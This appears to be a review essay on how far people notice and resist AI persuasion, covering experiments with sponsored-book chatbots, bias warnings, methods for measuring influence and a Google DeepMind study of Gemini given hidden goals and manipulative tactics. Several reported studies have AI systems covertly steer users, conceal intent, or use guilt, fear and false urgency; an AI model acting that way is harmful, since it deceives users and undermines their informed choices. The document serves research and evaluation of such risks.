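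steered towards a sponsored book ≥ 61.2% − 26.8% = 34.4%

steered and reported no bias ≥ 34.4% − 22.3% = 12.1%

At least 12.1% of shoppers therefore took a sponsored book because of the persuasion and saw no bias in the recommendations. Allowing for sampling error, that minimum could be as low as about 2%, but not zero. The true share is probably well above 12.1%, because some of the people who reported bias presumably noticed the sales pitch and chose another book.

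The same calculation doesn't show that the chatbot that concealed its intent steered anyone without their noticing, although we would most expect that version to go unnoticed. It steered at least 40.7% − 26.8% = 13.9% of shoppers, and 14.6% reported bias, so everyone it steered could have been among those who noticed. The same is true with labels, where at least 28.7% were steered and 39.9% reported bias.

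Salvi and colleagues also combine the last two columns into a single detection score, which is 9.5% for the concealed version. Subtracting that score from 13.9% doesn't restore the bound, because the score isn't a share of people. A shopper who named two books and was right about one counts as half, so the share who correctly spotted a sponsored book could be higher than 9.5%.

Still, the concealed version probably steered some people who didn't report bias. About 11% of shoppers reported bias even when the chatbot described every book neutrally. If a similar share in the concealed condition would have reported bias regardless, then for everyone who was steered to have reported it, nearly all of those shoppers would have to be among the 13.9% whom the chatbot steered, and hardly anyone who wasn't steered could have reported bias. The figures allow this, but it would be a strange coincidence.

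People made the opposite error with the search page. Nearly 12% of its users reported bias, and the page did list sponsored books first, but that order had no detectable effect on what people chose. When these users tried to name the books the page had favoured, they did little better than guessing.

The chatbots' wording may help explain why so few people noticed. They praised sponsored books lavishly, in descriptions that averaged 67 words longer than the rest. But people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached more caveats to the other books or described them flatly. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the pattern doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices. If they did, shoppers watching for a hard sell might have missed them, because a dull description of a rival book doesn't resemble an advertisement.

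### Knowing about the bias and standing by the choice

The labelled condition shows that participants' answers depend heavily on how they understand the word "bias". The researchers had told these participants that the chatbot would promote certain books, and the labels showed which ones, yet about 60% reported no bias. Some may have ignored the warning. Others may have thought that open promotion doesn't count as bias or, as Salvi and colleagues suggest, never connected the labels with the way the chatbot was talking. A "no" is therefore weak evidence that someone failed to notice the promotion. The same doubt applies to the 12.1%, who may have noticed the chatbot's enthusiastic selling without calling it biased.

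The labels did not clearly protect people either. Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with labels than without, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about one. Even with labels, the chatbot used the same sales talk and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

In other experiments, people knew that an AI was trying to inform or advise them and still misjudged how much it influenced them. *First Impressions* (2026) gave people AI summaries and user reviews of products, asked which had been more helpful, and compared the answers with how far each had moved their opinions. When people judged whether they would buy the product, they rated the more influential source as more helpful in 67.4% of cases. They underrated the AI summary in 27.8% and overrated it in 4.8%.

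The two-thirds figure is less impressive than it sounds, because people ranked the summary first only 15.6% of the time, and anyone who always answered "the reviews" would often have been right. People were also asked about helpfulness, and someone can find the reviews more helpful while knowing that they had already made up their mind from the summary, which was quicker to read. Still, when people got the order wrong, they mostly gave the AI too little credit.

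People can also be right when they report being influenced. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI used participants' personal information in its arguments without telling them. They reported feeling more influenced, and their answers did change. Participants who considered themselves less expert reported more influence than others, and their behaviour showed they were more susceptible.

People can be content with a choice without knowing what caused it. After choosing a book, Salvi's participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Of those who had used the openly persuasive chatbot, 37.6% kept the book, compared with 30.3% of those who had used the neutral one, a difference that chance could explain. The two groups were about equally confident that the book suited them. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced participants rather than merely getting them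 to comply.

That may be too strong, since most people in every group preferred the dollar. The sponsored books were also as good as the others on average, so a shopper whom the chatbot had steered from one promising novel to another had little to regret. Shoppers could truthfully say they were happy with their book even if they would have chosen a different one had the chatbot kept to neutral descriptions, just as people in the choice-blindness experiments could sincerely praise a face they had rejected.

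The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book after using the persuasive chatbot, 26 (about one in six) now took the dollar. On the search page, 10 of about 133 did so. Most people stood by their choice even after they learned how the chatbot had been used to influence it. Those who gave up the book may have decided that it had never really appealed to them, or they may have resented the trick.

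### Telling a chatbot more

An AI can also affect how much people reveal about themselves, and researchers can check self-reports of this against a record of the conversation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that remembered the previous days' conversations, one that knew the person's answers to a long questionnaire, or one that knew nothing about them.

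Each day, participants rated how deep and intimate the conversation had been. Their ratings rose over the week by about the same amount in all three groups. Software also counted how often people disclosed something personal, such as an opinion, a feeling or an experience. These counts rose in every group too, so people were right that they were opening up, but the counts rose faster with the chatbot that remembered. Its users averaged 3.34 disclosures, compared with 3.04 among users of the chatbot that knew nothing.

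There is only weak evidence that the chatbot's memory led people to share about a tenth more without noticing. The count was an exploratory analysis, and the difference between the two averages falls just short of statistical significance. The measures also capture different things, because someone can mention more facts about a sister or a job without the conversation becoming more intimate.

Participants noticed the personalisation: those who talked to either of the informed chatbots rated it as much more tailored to them than others rated the third. But if the effect on disclosure is real, they could not have been expected to notice it. It amounts to an extra disclosure every three or four conversations, and each person talked to only one chatbot, so they could not compare what they disclosed with what they would have told a chatbot that forgot them overnight.

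## Whether noticing an influence protects against it

Warnings about a biased writing assistant and labels on sponsored books did not clearly protect the people who saw them, but other warnings have worked better. Noticing an influence is only the first step in undoing it, and the later steps can also fail.

### How to undo an influence

In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out what people must do to remove an unwanted influence from a judgement:

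1. Notice the influence.
2. Want to correct it.
3. Know which way it pushes and how far.
4. Be able to adjust the judgement by that amount.

Suppose a teacher is marking an essay in beautiful handwriting. She would give it 60 out of 100 if it were typed, but the handwriting leads her to give it 68. The mark stays at 68 if she doesn't notice this, or if she notices but thinks neatness deserves a reward.

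If she wants to be fair, she has to decide how much to take off:

remaining influence = original influence − correction

If she takes off two points, six points of influence remain. If she takes off 15, the essay gets 53, and the pupil loses marks for writing neatly. If she wrongly suspects that envy has made her harsh, she will add points and make the error worse.

Knowing the size of an influence doesn't always let someone correct for it. If a teacher knows that an influence raised an essay's mark by eight, she can subtract eight. But she can't make herself enjoy the essay less when she is choosing the one she enjoyed most to read aloud.

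A teacher who notices that handwriting influences her marking will find the size of the influence especially hard to know, because it depends on what mark she would have given the same essay had she not seen the handwriting. If pupils type their essays, she doesn't have to correct for handwriting.

Wilson and Brekke's survey of the evidence, quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias*, found that noticing an influence sometimes removed the bias and sometimes led people to correct too little, too much or not at all. In one line of research, people who had been led to think about kindness rated a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. When they realised that something arbitrary had made them think of kindness, they often overcorrected and rated the stranger as less kind. This example is now less secure, because a large 2018 replication of a classic priming experiment found almost no priming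 effect for people to correct.

### Learning that it works on you

People can know that a trick exists and still think it only works on others. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Brad Sagarin and colleagues tested a remedy by teaching students to check whether the authority in an advertisement was a real expert on the product or just dressed up as one. Students who learned this rule found fake authorities less persuasive and real experts more persuasive.

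In a later experiment, the researchers told some students that such advertisements fool people. Other students said how convincing they found an advertisement with a fake authority, and the researchers then pointed out that anyone who had found it even somewhat convincing had been fooled. The training worked better after this demonstration. *Instilling Resistance to Scarcity Advertisement* (Coutinho and Sagarin, 2007) used the same approach against false claims that a product is scarce.

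Students who only heard that people get fooled could assume this meant other people. Those who learned Milgram's 65% figure seem to have done something similar, since they raised their forecasts for the average person but not for themselves. However, Sagarin's students only rated advertisements, so the training may have changed what they said more than what they would have bought.

### People who spot a chatbot's bias

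Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, compared people who noticed an AI's bias with people who didn't. The researchers randomly assigned 299 American Democrats and Republicans to a chatbot with a hidden liberal slant, a hidden conservative slant or no deliberate slant. Participants used it to learn about two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. They also played a mayor dividing a budget between schools, welfare, public safety and veterans, and could revise their plan after discussing it with the chatbot.

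The slanted chatbots influenced people in both tasks, including those from the opposing party. After talking to the conservative chatbot, for example, Democrats cut the schools' share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5.

At the end, 54% of those who had used a slanted chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between those who had spotted the bias and those who had not, and concluded that the chatbots had influenced both groups similarly.

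The test they used could easily have missed a difference. They scored shifts towards the conservative side as positive and shifts towards the liberal side as negative, then estimated a single effect of spotting the bias across all the chatbots. Suppose people who missed the bias moved one point towards their chatbot's side, while people who spotted it moved half a point. Spotting the bias would then change the average score from −1 to −0.5 with the liberal chatbot, and from +1 to +0.5 with the conservative one. These changes of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel out, so the test would show no effect even though spotting the bias had halved its influence.

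The cancelling should be weaker for topics liberals tend to favour, because only the conservative chatbot moved people further than the neutral one. Fisher and colleagues found no clear difference there either, but acknowledge they may have had too few participants to detect one.

The same problem affects their more hopeful finding, that knowing about AI offers some protection. On topics that conservatives favour, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people ended up with more liberal views than other Democrats. But the analysis combined all three chatbots, including the liberal one, whose bias encouraged a shift to the left, so it doesn't show that these Democrats resisted.

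People also weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias. A Democrat whose chatbot kept contradicting her had more chance to notice its slant, but she may also have been under more pressure to change her mind. The experiment shows that many people can notice bias in a chatbot that still shifts opinion on average, but not whether noticing it protects them.

### Warnings about mistakes

Researchers can avoid that problem by randomly choosing whom to warn. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. A sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones or, in another version of the task, more light cells than dark. An AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It diagnosed 50 correctly but got all ten samples of one type wrong, those in which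 the two colours were split 60 to 40. Participants then diagnosed 25 more samples without the AI.

In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misdiagnosed 13% of the samples for which the AI's recommendation was wrong. Students told that 80% of the recommendations were correct misdiagnosed 20% of those samples, and students told neither misdiagnosed 29%. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was clear, and only in the second half of the assisted phase. Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy, but the experiment did not detect a difference between those two messages.

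In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group who worked without the AI. The table shows how often each group made mistakes. The samples in the middle column were as evenly mixed as the misleading ones, but the AI diagnosed them correctly.

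| Group | AI on, and wrong | AI on, and right | AI off, samples of the type it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI, with a warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| Used the AI, without a warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| Never used the AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |

This time the warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. After the AI was switched off, the warned group repeated its mistake less often than the unwarned group, but that difference could be due to chance. In the two experiments combined, the error rate on the misleading samples was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. The warning probably helps a little, but people who used the AI still did far worse on these samples than people who had never seen its advice.

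Most participants noticed without a warning that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of each group that used it said they had noticed errors, and they estimated its error rate at about 20% on average, close to the true rate of 17%. In the first experiment, the students who got no information about accuracy estimated the error rate best but followed the bad advice most often.

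Many also knew roughly how much they had relied on the AI, but they had still followed its bad advice. In all three experiments, people who had made more errors on the misleading samples tended to say they had followed the AI's advice more (correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6).

### Warnings about political bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested warnings about a chatbot's politics. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Everyone had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of one such belief. Beforehand, they saw one of four things:

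- no message
- a notice that AI systems may be biased, without saying in which direction
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed
- a similar warning, plus a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party and details of his donations or political remarks

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no message, 0.93 among those who saw the plain party warning, and 0.86 among those who saw the warning about Altman. The two warnings weakened persuasion by 23% and 28%, significantly more than the notice that named no direction, but most of the chatbot's effect remained.

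The 28% may be an underestimate. Everyone had a conversation, so there was no comparison group to show whether some of the 1.20-point fall might have happened anyway, as when students with extreme views on spanking drifted back towards the middle. If 0.2 points of the fall were this kind of drift, the warning about Altman removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00 points, or 34%.

People who saw that warning wrote more and argued more than people who saw no message, so they had not lost interest in the conversation.

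### Why some warnings work better than others

Telling people which way a bias runs seems to help. *Debiasing Through Observational Learning* credits the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff with distinguishing, in 1982, between describing a bias's direction and merely warning that it may exist. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results support the distinction, but other experiments fit it less well. Vicente and Matute's general warning had some success, while the labels in the bookshop experiment identified individual sponsored books and still didn't clearly help.

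Whether people can check the answer may also matter. Someone judging which colour is more common in a tissue sample can ignore the AI and look for themselves, but after writing an essay about the death penalty with a biased assistant, they can't find out what they would have thought without it. They may know that the assistant pushed them towards abolition, but not by how much. Even when people can check, they may not bother, or may not trust their own eyes over the AI's label.

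Distrust gives people a reason to resist a message. A Republican who thinks a chatbot favours Democrats has a reason to argue with everything it tells him, whereas a shopper who would be happy with either of two novels has little reason to resist a sales pitch. People can argue with a message without knowing what they would otherwise have thought, but distrust does not help them judge whether they have discounted it by the right amount.

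These explanations come from comparing experiments that used different chatbots, tasks and warnings, so they are still guesses. To test them, researchers could give the same warning to people who can check the chatbot's claims and people who can't, and vary how much reason each group has to distrust the chatbot.

### When a warning blocks good advice

DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings made people harder to persuade but left more of them with mistaken beliefs. The chatbot was defending the consensus among economists on rent control, and it had been instructed not to invent evidence. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken belief, 34% of those who saw no message dropped it completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the warning about Altman. Altman's donations had no bearing on whether the chatbot was right. If its arguments were sound, people who discounted them because of his politics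 were overcorrecting, like the teacher who takes 15 points off for neat handwriting.

A training exercise also seems to have made people more resistant to both good and bad causes. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 people either watched a video on the history of AI or spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. The players predicted the next word, imitated model answers and chose the response that would earn the highest reward. Some of the examples showed how a model learns to persuade. Each participant then met an AI agent that either asked for donations to Save the Children, tried to get money out of them by any means, or recommended hotels and favoured certain "featured" ones.

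The exercise cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%, which means a smaller percentage cut in the number of people persuaded. Without the exercise, 32.4% of people agreed to pay the agent whose only goal was to get money, so the odds of paying were 0.324 to 0.676, or 0.48. If the exercise had its average effect here, it would cut the odds to 0.28, and about 22% of people would pay. The 42% estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error covers reductions in the odds from a few per cent to about 65%.

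Participants also knew that no real money was involved, so their decisions were closer to predictions of what they would do, and people often predict more resistance than they show. They may have learned from the exercise that refusing was the sensible answer.

All three agents persuaded a smaller share of people, including the one raising money for charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that such general resistance could also block useful persuasion. They see some signs of discernment, because among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the exercise promised more to the charity and less to the agent that just wanted money. But these groups were small, and the exercise may have changed who agreed to pay.

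It is also unclear why the exercise worked. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, but those scores did not predict who resisted. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the exercise and after the video. People who did the exercise rated the hotel agent as more persuasive than others did, although fewer of them chose a hotel it favoured.

Warnings don't always make people reject good advice. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people working alone misdiagnosed 13% of the samples in the middle column of the table, so the AI's correct advice was useful. People warned about the AI misdiagnosed only 5%, almost as few as those who hadn't been warned. In the second experiment, warned and unwarned people did equally well on these samples.

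Sagarin's students did better still, becoming more receptive to real experts as well as more resistant to fake ones. They had learned a rule for telling the two apart, and the people diagnosing tissue samples could check the AI's label against the picture. The warnings about ChatGPT's politics only gave people a reason to distrust it, whether it was right or wrong.

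## How to test how far an AI can manipulate people

A developer deciding whether a chatbot needs a warning, or whether to release it, has to find out how strongly it can influence people and by what means. Asking its users is easy but unreliable, because many of the people an AI sways don't notice. Researchers have also measured opinions before and after a conversation, compared people who used the AI with people who did not, and recorded whether participants signed a petition or gave money.

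### Ratings of persuasiveness

The simplest test is to show people a message and ask how convincing it is. Researchers call the answer perceived persuasiveness, and health campaigns often use it to choose between draft advertisements. In *Developing Tobacco Risk Communications for Young Adults Susceptible to Dual Use* (2026), for example, people said whether a message discouraged them from smoking or vaping, and whether it would motivate people to quit. They had to judge how the message affected them and predict how it would affect others, and people often get both wrong.

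In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages, each with ratings of how persuasive the messages seemed and a measure of how much they actually persuaded people. The higher-rated message was more effective in only 58% of the comparisons, and O'Keefe could not rule out that the ratings were no better than chance.

Researchers who defend ratings often cite Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, who combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. O'Keefe replied that this correlation compares people, whereas a campaign needs to compare messages. Someone who already hates smoking may praise any anti-smoking advertisement and also resolve never to smoke, whichever one they see. Suppose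 three people see message A and three others see message B:

| | Ratings | Change in attitude | Average rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 3, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Message B | 2, 4, 6 | 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 5 |

Ratings and attitude change correlate at 0.83 across these six people, but the message with the higher average rating changed their attitudes less.

Those who defend the use of ratings have better evidence in a randomised trial by Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*. According to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, an advertising study that itself relied on ratings, the trial found that anti-vaping advertisements people rated as more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later.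 A single trial about vaping can't show how often ratings would pick the better of two messages on another subject.

Some research on AI persuasion has used ratings too. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. One of them, on vaccination messages written by GPT-3, measured only how effective people thought the messages were. The meta-analysis took two of its 12 results from this study and averaged them with measurements of opinions and behaviour.

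Ratings can also mislead developers about which AI system is more persuasive. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models. They rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the other models on most qualities, such as how accurate and compelling it was, but the researchers found no reliable difference in how far the models moved opinions. A developer who looked only at the ratings might have concluded that GPT-5 was the least persuasive.

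### Saying that one's mind has changed

On ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Because a delta is meant to mark a change in the person's own view, it is closer than a rating to what a test of influence should measure. But it is still a self-report, and it comes from people who sought out opposing arguments. They may award a delta to thank a stranger for a thoughtful reply (a form of response substitution), and they won't award one if their view shifted without their noticing.

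Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues used a similar measure in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026). Each of 770 Italians talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or math anxiety. After each conversation, they said how much it had changed their views. People who trusted AI more, or who were more agreeable or outgoing, tended to report more change, and the researchers concluded that these people were more susceptible.

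Another explanation is that agreeable people are more willing to say that a conversation influenced them. People who reported no change may have changed without noticing. Participants also rated their conviction in their original position every week, and these ratings stayed fairly stable. But all participants discussed their topic with a chatbot, so there was no control group.

### Opinions before and after

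If researchers ask for an opinion before and after a conversation, participants don't have to remember their old opinion or judge whether it changed. But answers also drift for reasons other than the conversation. In *DeliberationBench*, individual answers about political proposals moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, counting movement in either direction, and some of that movement would have happened without any influence.

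A randomly assigned control group solves this problem. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, then had them talk to an AI or a human who argued for it. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. Everyone then rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared the groups' averages.

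### Petitions and donations

Moving a slider on a survey takes almost no effort, and a changed answer may never lead to action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI argued for a cause such as protecting trees or reducing the risk of nuclear war, without revealing that it had instructions to persuade. Control participants talked to an AI about a neutral topic. Everyone could then sign the petition on a separate website, using their name and email address.

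The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they also led people to give about 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. In the second, they made people 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a 25p donation to it.

Attitudes towards the petitions also improved, but the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight. An AI that could combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points.

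The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.18 across the eight strategies and 0.05 across 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment. Both correlations are uncertain. With only eight strategies, the margin of error for the first runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship is still possible. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes them harder to rank.

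An exploratory analysis suggests why attitudes and signatures might diverge. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among people who had. An AI can get a woman who already wants more trees protected to sign without changing her opinion. Researchers who measured only opinions would miss the AI's influence on her, while counting only signatures could lead them to think she had changed her mind.

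O'Keefe's later review of 317 studies, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), covered 22 ways to vary a message and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Attitudes may therefore be a reasonable guide to which wording will work better, but the petition experiments show that measuring them can't safely replace testing behaviour.

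In their comparison of AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also measured real donations. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. A donation is much better evidence of influence than a rating. But people also give out of guilt, or because they have heard a good reason to, so a donation doesn't show whether the AI manipulated them.

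### Google DeepMind's experiments

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure manipulation separately from influence in general. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India). Chance decided which of three things each participant did:

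- They talked to an AI that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- They talked to an AI that had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- They read information cards that favoured one side, and did not talk to an AI.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how much they supported a policy, how they would divide an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. They answered again after at least five exchanges with the AI, or after reading the cards.

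If people started out neutral or on the side that the AI or the cards favoured, the researchers counted their opinion as strengthened when they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. If people started on the other side, the researchers counted their opinion as flipped when they crossed the midpoint.

The researchers then invited participants to act. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see an adviser and stake an extra bonus on their chosen investments. In the health experiments, they could ask for advice about their chosen supplement and use their bonus to pay for a trial of it. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, but participants learned this only afterwards.

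The table gives the share of people who did each thing, with the three countries combined.

| Outcome | AI told to manipulate | AI given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: opinion strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: opinion flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: gave money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: opinion strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
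| Finance: opinion flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: opinion strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: opinion flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On policy and finance, both versions of the AI changed opinions more than the cards did. They also led more people to sign a petition and to stake their bonus, but the differences in donations and requests for an adviser could be due to chance. The effects on behaviour were much smaller than the effects on opinion. In health, the AI had no detectable effect on behaviour. The version told to manipulate flipped more opinions than the cards did, but the version given only a goal strengthened fewer opinions than the cards did.

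The AI looks weakest in health partly because the cards it was compared with there were so persuasive. They were reviews by people who had tried the supplements, and 58% of readers who were already neutral or on the favoured side became much more convinced. In finance, where the cards gave the views of analysts, only 17% did. The AI told to manipulate actually strengthened more opinions in health than in finance.

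The finance results have another weakness. People bet their bonus on the strategy they had settled on, even if it went against the AI's advice. The extra bets could therefore have come from people feeling more confident after discussing investments, rather than from people following the AI's advice.

Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more willing to sign petitions or spend money in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them became more convinced of their existing view. But these comparisons include people who only read the cards, so the differences may reflect how readily people in each country sign or spend in general. They don't show that the AI had more influence in one country than another.

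### Counting manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to check every AI reply in the policy experiments for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, false urgency and blaming another group of people. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the AI given only a goal. Yet the two versions were about equally successful at changing opinions and getting signatures, so how often a model manipulates is a poor guide to how many people it will influence.

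Most of the AI's effect on policy opinions evidently didn't depend on the extra tactics. It may have come from ordinary argument, the attention people give to a conversation, or the tactics that both versions used. Instructions to manipulate did make a difference in health, where 55% of opponents switched to the side of the AI told to manipulate, compared with 41% for the other version. However, the researchers didn't count tactics in those conversations.

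People were less likely to be swayed when the AI appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to be swayed when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. But the AI may have turned to guilt and fear when someone was already resisting, just as Milgram's experimenter may have argued mostly with people who were about to leave, so this doesn't prove that those appeals backfire. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to assign each tactic at random.

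Counting tactics is itself difficult. The language model agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with human judges on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, looked for a link between manipulative language and belief change in everyday advice. They had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o about matters such as loneliness or whether to start investing. Some versions of the AI had a harmful hidden aim, such as making people more dependent on it, and others had a helpful one or none. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related belief, such as that AI can provide emotional support, from 0 to 100.

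The researchers then scored the conversations with four published methods for assessing manipulation, deception or persuasion. None of the scores for manipulation or deception was detectably related to how far people's beliefs had moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5 was related, with a correlation of just 0.14. However, the researchers counted movement in either direction, including careless changes on the slider, and that noise could hide a weak link between manipulation and belief change.

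AI models did better when they predicted a person's second answer from the conversation and the first answer. Correlations between predicted and actual changes were roughly 0.4 to 0.5. Shen and colleagues conclude that models underestimate how far people move, but their results are more mixed. Participants' beliefs rose by 3.3 points on average. Without personal details about them, GPT-4o predicted a rise of 2.0, but Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted 5.5 and Llama 3.1 6.1. These are old models and newer ones may be better calibrated, but a developer would still have to check their predictions against real people.

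### When a change of mind is not manipulation

Even a perfect measure of influence would not be a measure of manipulation, because honest arguments change minds too.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest comparing an AI's influence with the influence of a deliberative poll, which many people consider legitimate. In this method, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions. The citizens then read balanced briefings, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and give their opinions again.

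*DeliberationBench* uses 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The researchers asked participants to treat the AI as a discussion partner and did not tell the AI to persuade them. Proposals that had gained more support during the polls also tended to gain more after conversations with the AI. A control group that talked to the AI about travel showed no such pattern.

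The deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by an average of 0.31 points, but the conversations with AI left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

The comparison is useful for detecting political bias, but less so for detecting manipulation, which depends on how someone's mind changed. An AI could use invented statistics to win support for a proposal that deliberating citizens also came to favour. An honest AI might move people away from the poll's result because it knew about evidence that appeared after the poll. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may change minds by different means than a poll does, and that its influence could sometimes be better. They recommend investigating large differences case by case.

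To measure manipulation more directly, researchers could keep an AI's goal and facts the same and randomly assign whether it uses one tactic, such as a false deadline. Any difference in how many people it influenced would be due to that tactic. The DeepMind study came close, but its two versions differed in several tactics at once, and only one had instructions not to deceive.

### Low stakes and European law

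All these experiments used volunteers, and most paid people for their attention. Outside a study, someone might close the chat window after the first message, so the experiments may overstate how many people an AI would influence. But they may understate what it could do to someone who talks to it every day for months. Most of the conversations lasted only minutes. Carrillo and colleagues held four weekly sessions, but relied heavily on self-reports.

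The stakes were also low. A person may risk a dollar on a chatbot's advice but not their savings. Participants may also have trusted the researchers not to let anything bad happen, as some of Milgram's participants said they had trusted Yale. Researchers can't ethically remove these limits by letting an AI talk people into ruinous investments or dangerous treatments.

This makes it hard to test for what European law forbids. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to make one they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

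Transcripts can provide evidence of the technique, and a randomised experiment can show that a group of people would, on average, have decided differently without it. Significant harm is much harder to show in advance. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measured less serious outcomes, so a regulator would have to use evidence that people staked a dollar on an invented fund to argue that someone could lose their savings. If a person had already lost their savings, the harm would be clear, but nobody could observe what that person would have done without the AI.

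## What studies of human influence imply about AI

An experiment can show a developer how many people a chatbot swayed, but it can't show a particular user whether they would be one of them. People who say "an AI could not manipulate me" are usually relying on a sense of their own character. The research on human influence suggests an argument for giving that sense little weight:

1. People are poor judges of what moves them.
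2. They overestimate how much they would resist.
3. An AI can use some of the same means of influence.
4. So a person's belief that an AI could not manipulate them is weak evidence that it could not.

People don't misjudge everything that influences them. Those choosing between holiday homes, for example, described fairly accurately how they had weighed size against kitchens. People tend to miss influences they don't think of as reasons, such as the order in which four identical pairs of stockings are laid out. An AI can influence people in either way. If a chatbot convinces a man with a striking fact about rent control, he may know exactly which fact convinced him, but he is less likely to notice that the chatbot described the alternatives blandly.

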